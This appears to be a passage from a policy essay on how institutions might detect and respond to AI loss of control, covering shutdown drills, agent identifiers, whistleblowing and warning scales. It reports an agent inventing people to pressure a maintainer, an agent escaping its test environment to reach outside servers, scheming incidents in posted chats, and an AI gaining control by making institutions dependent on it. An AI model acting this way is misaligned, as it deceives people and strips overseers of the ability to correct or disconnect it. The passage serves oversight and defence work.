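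There is some evidence that people can become less skilled at a task within months of getting AI help with it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study didn't assign patients at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

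Switching off a useful AI does harm. In the hospital example from *Takeover Not Required*, 100 more people would die during a week without the AI. A hospital would instead have to test small parts of its work, use old cases, or have staff decide while the AI stood by to catch mistakes, but none of these reproduces a complete and sudden shutdown.

A failed test also isn't evidence that the AI is plotting, because an organisation that depends on an honest, very good AI will fail just as badly as one that a misaligned AI has made dependent. The test is therefore poor at distinguishing co-option from handover, but it is useful against both because in either case people have lost a choice they may need. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have given up their authority, and suggests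 that repeated measurements might reveal the trend. If an organisation needed two hours to take over last year and two weeks this year, it has become more dependent on the AI, which matters whatever the cause.

### Knowing when an AI is acting

All of these comparisons require knowing which AI was involved in a decision, and at present people often don't know. A cybersecurity specialist told Bollinger and colleagues that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because that makes no difference to stopping the attack. On RentAHuman, the labels don't reliably show whether a person or an AI agent placed a listing.

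Guessing from a text whether an AI wrote it has worked badly. OpenAI's 2023 tool for recognising AI writing caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it within six months of its release. Having operators label their agents is more promising. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, with information about the system attached. If a problem appeared in one ministry, investigators could then find the other offices using the same model.

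Operators would have to maintain the identifiers, and websites and offices would have to check them. Strict checks could force ordinary people to prove that they are human and give up some privacy. A valid identifier also does not show what an agent is trying to do. Most identified agents will be harmless, so treating every one as suspicious would produce almost entirely false alarms.

Identifying AIs as AIs would help most when an agent invents people, as the agent in AISI's July test did to pressure a maintainer. It would not make an AI adviser more visible if everyone already knows it is an AI.

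### People who report

Reports from insiders have the best record of any warning sign inside an institution. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveyed its members about 1,921 cases of workplace fraud for a 2024 report. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Outside audits exposed 3%. The survey covered only frauds that were caught, so it doesn't show how many a tip line would miss.

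They also depend on somebody listening. According to Grimes, Whitehurst's superiors at the FBI ignored several hundred letters he wrote to them between 1992 and 1997. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), which models how reports fail in Britain's National Health Service, assumes that colleagues are more likely to conspire against a genuine report than a malicious one, because a cover-up is worth the risk only if the report is credible and damaging. If so, a proven cover-up is evidence that the report was true, but it is usually discovered after managers have rejected the report. Somebody outside the organisation should therefore keep a copy of every report.

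False alarms are common here too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It gave awards to 47 people that year. An office that received reports about AI would probably hear from many people who had simply had a strange conversation with a chatbot.

Users post some of those conversations publicly, where researchers can study them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 that were posted between October 2025 and March 2026. Bollinger and colleagues report that the think tank found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, or about one in every 260 conversations. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold, though this may be partly because people used AI agents more and posted about them more. This kind of monitoring needs no cooperation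 from developers, but it finds only what users noticed and chose to share.

Legal protection for people who report AI risks mostly doesn't cover those who would see an AI influencing an institution. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects certain employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Somani and colleagues recommend reporting channels and safeguards for developers' staff. A procurement officer who thinks the ministry's AI is favouring one supplier works for neither the developer nor an AI regulator. The officer would have to rely on general rules for public employees, and might not know that the suspicion had anything to do with AI safety. Replacing such officers with AI would remove this warning sign altogether. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about staff who might expose a coup.

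### From a warning to a response

Somebody also has to decide when a warning is serious enough to act on. In their 2025 report for RAND, Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks also differ on how to raise the alarm.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven indicators, including deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without permission. The last of these includes recruiting human helpers. The paper's warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when corrective measures no longer work. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in real use, several indicators in a single case, signs of strategic concealment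 and measurable harm.

The scale suits an agent that breaks out of its limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applies the same indicators to an OpenAI agent that left its test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper counts this as acquiring resources without authorisation. But an AI whose managers kept giving it more authority might never do anything unauthorised, so it could stay near level 0 until people tried to take that authority back.

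Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory incident reporting, tracking of computing resources and regular exercises in which developers practise raising the alarm. These measures would help most against an AI building its own means, because developers, chip sellers and cloud companies hold most of the evidence. They would help less against an AI that had become a trusted adviser to several ministries, because those ministries would also have to join the exercises and have some way of working without it.

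The report also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little research on what to do after that point, and proposes preparing institutions and infrastructure as well as ways to contain the AI. For an AI inside an institution, the resource may be the institution's dependence on it. A hospital that has practised working without its AI can disconnect it on fairly weak evidence, because a false alarm would mean a slow and difficult day. Without that practice, disconnecting the AI would put patients at risk, so the hospital would need to be almost certain that the threat was real.
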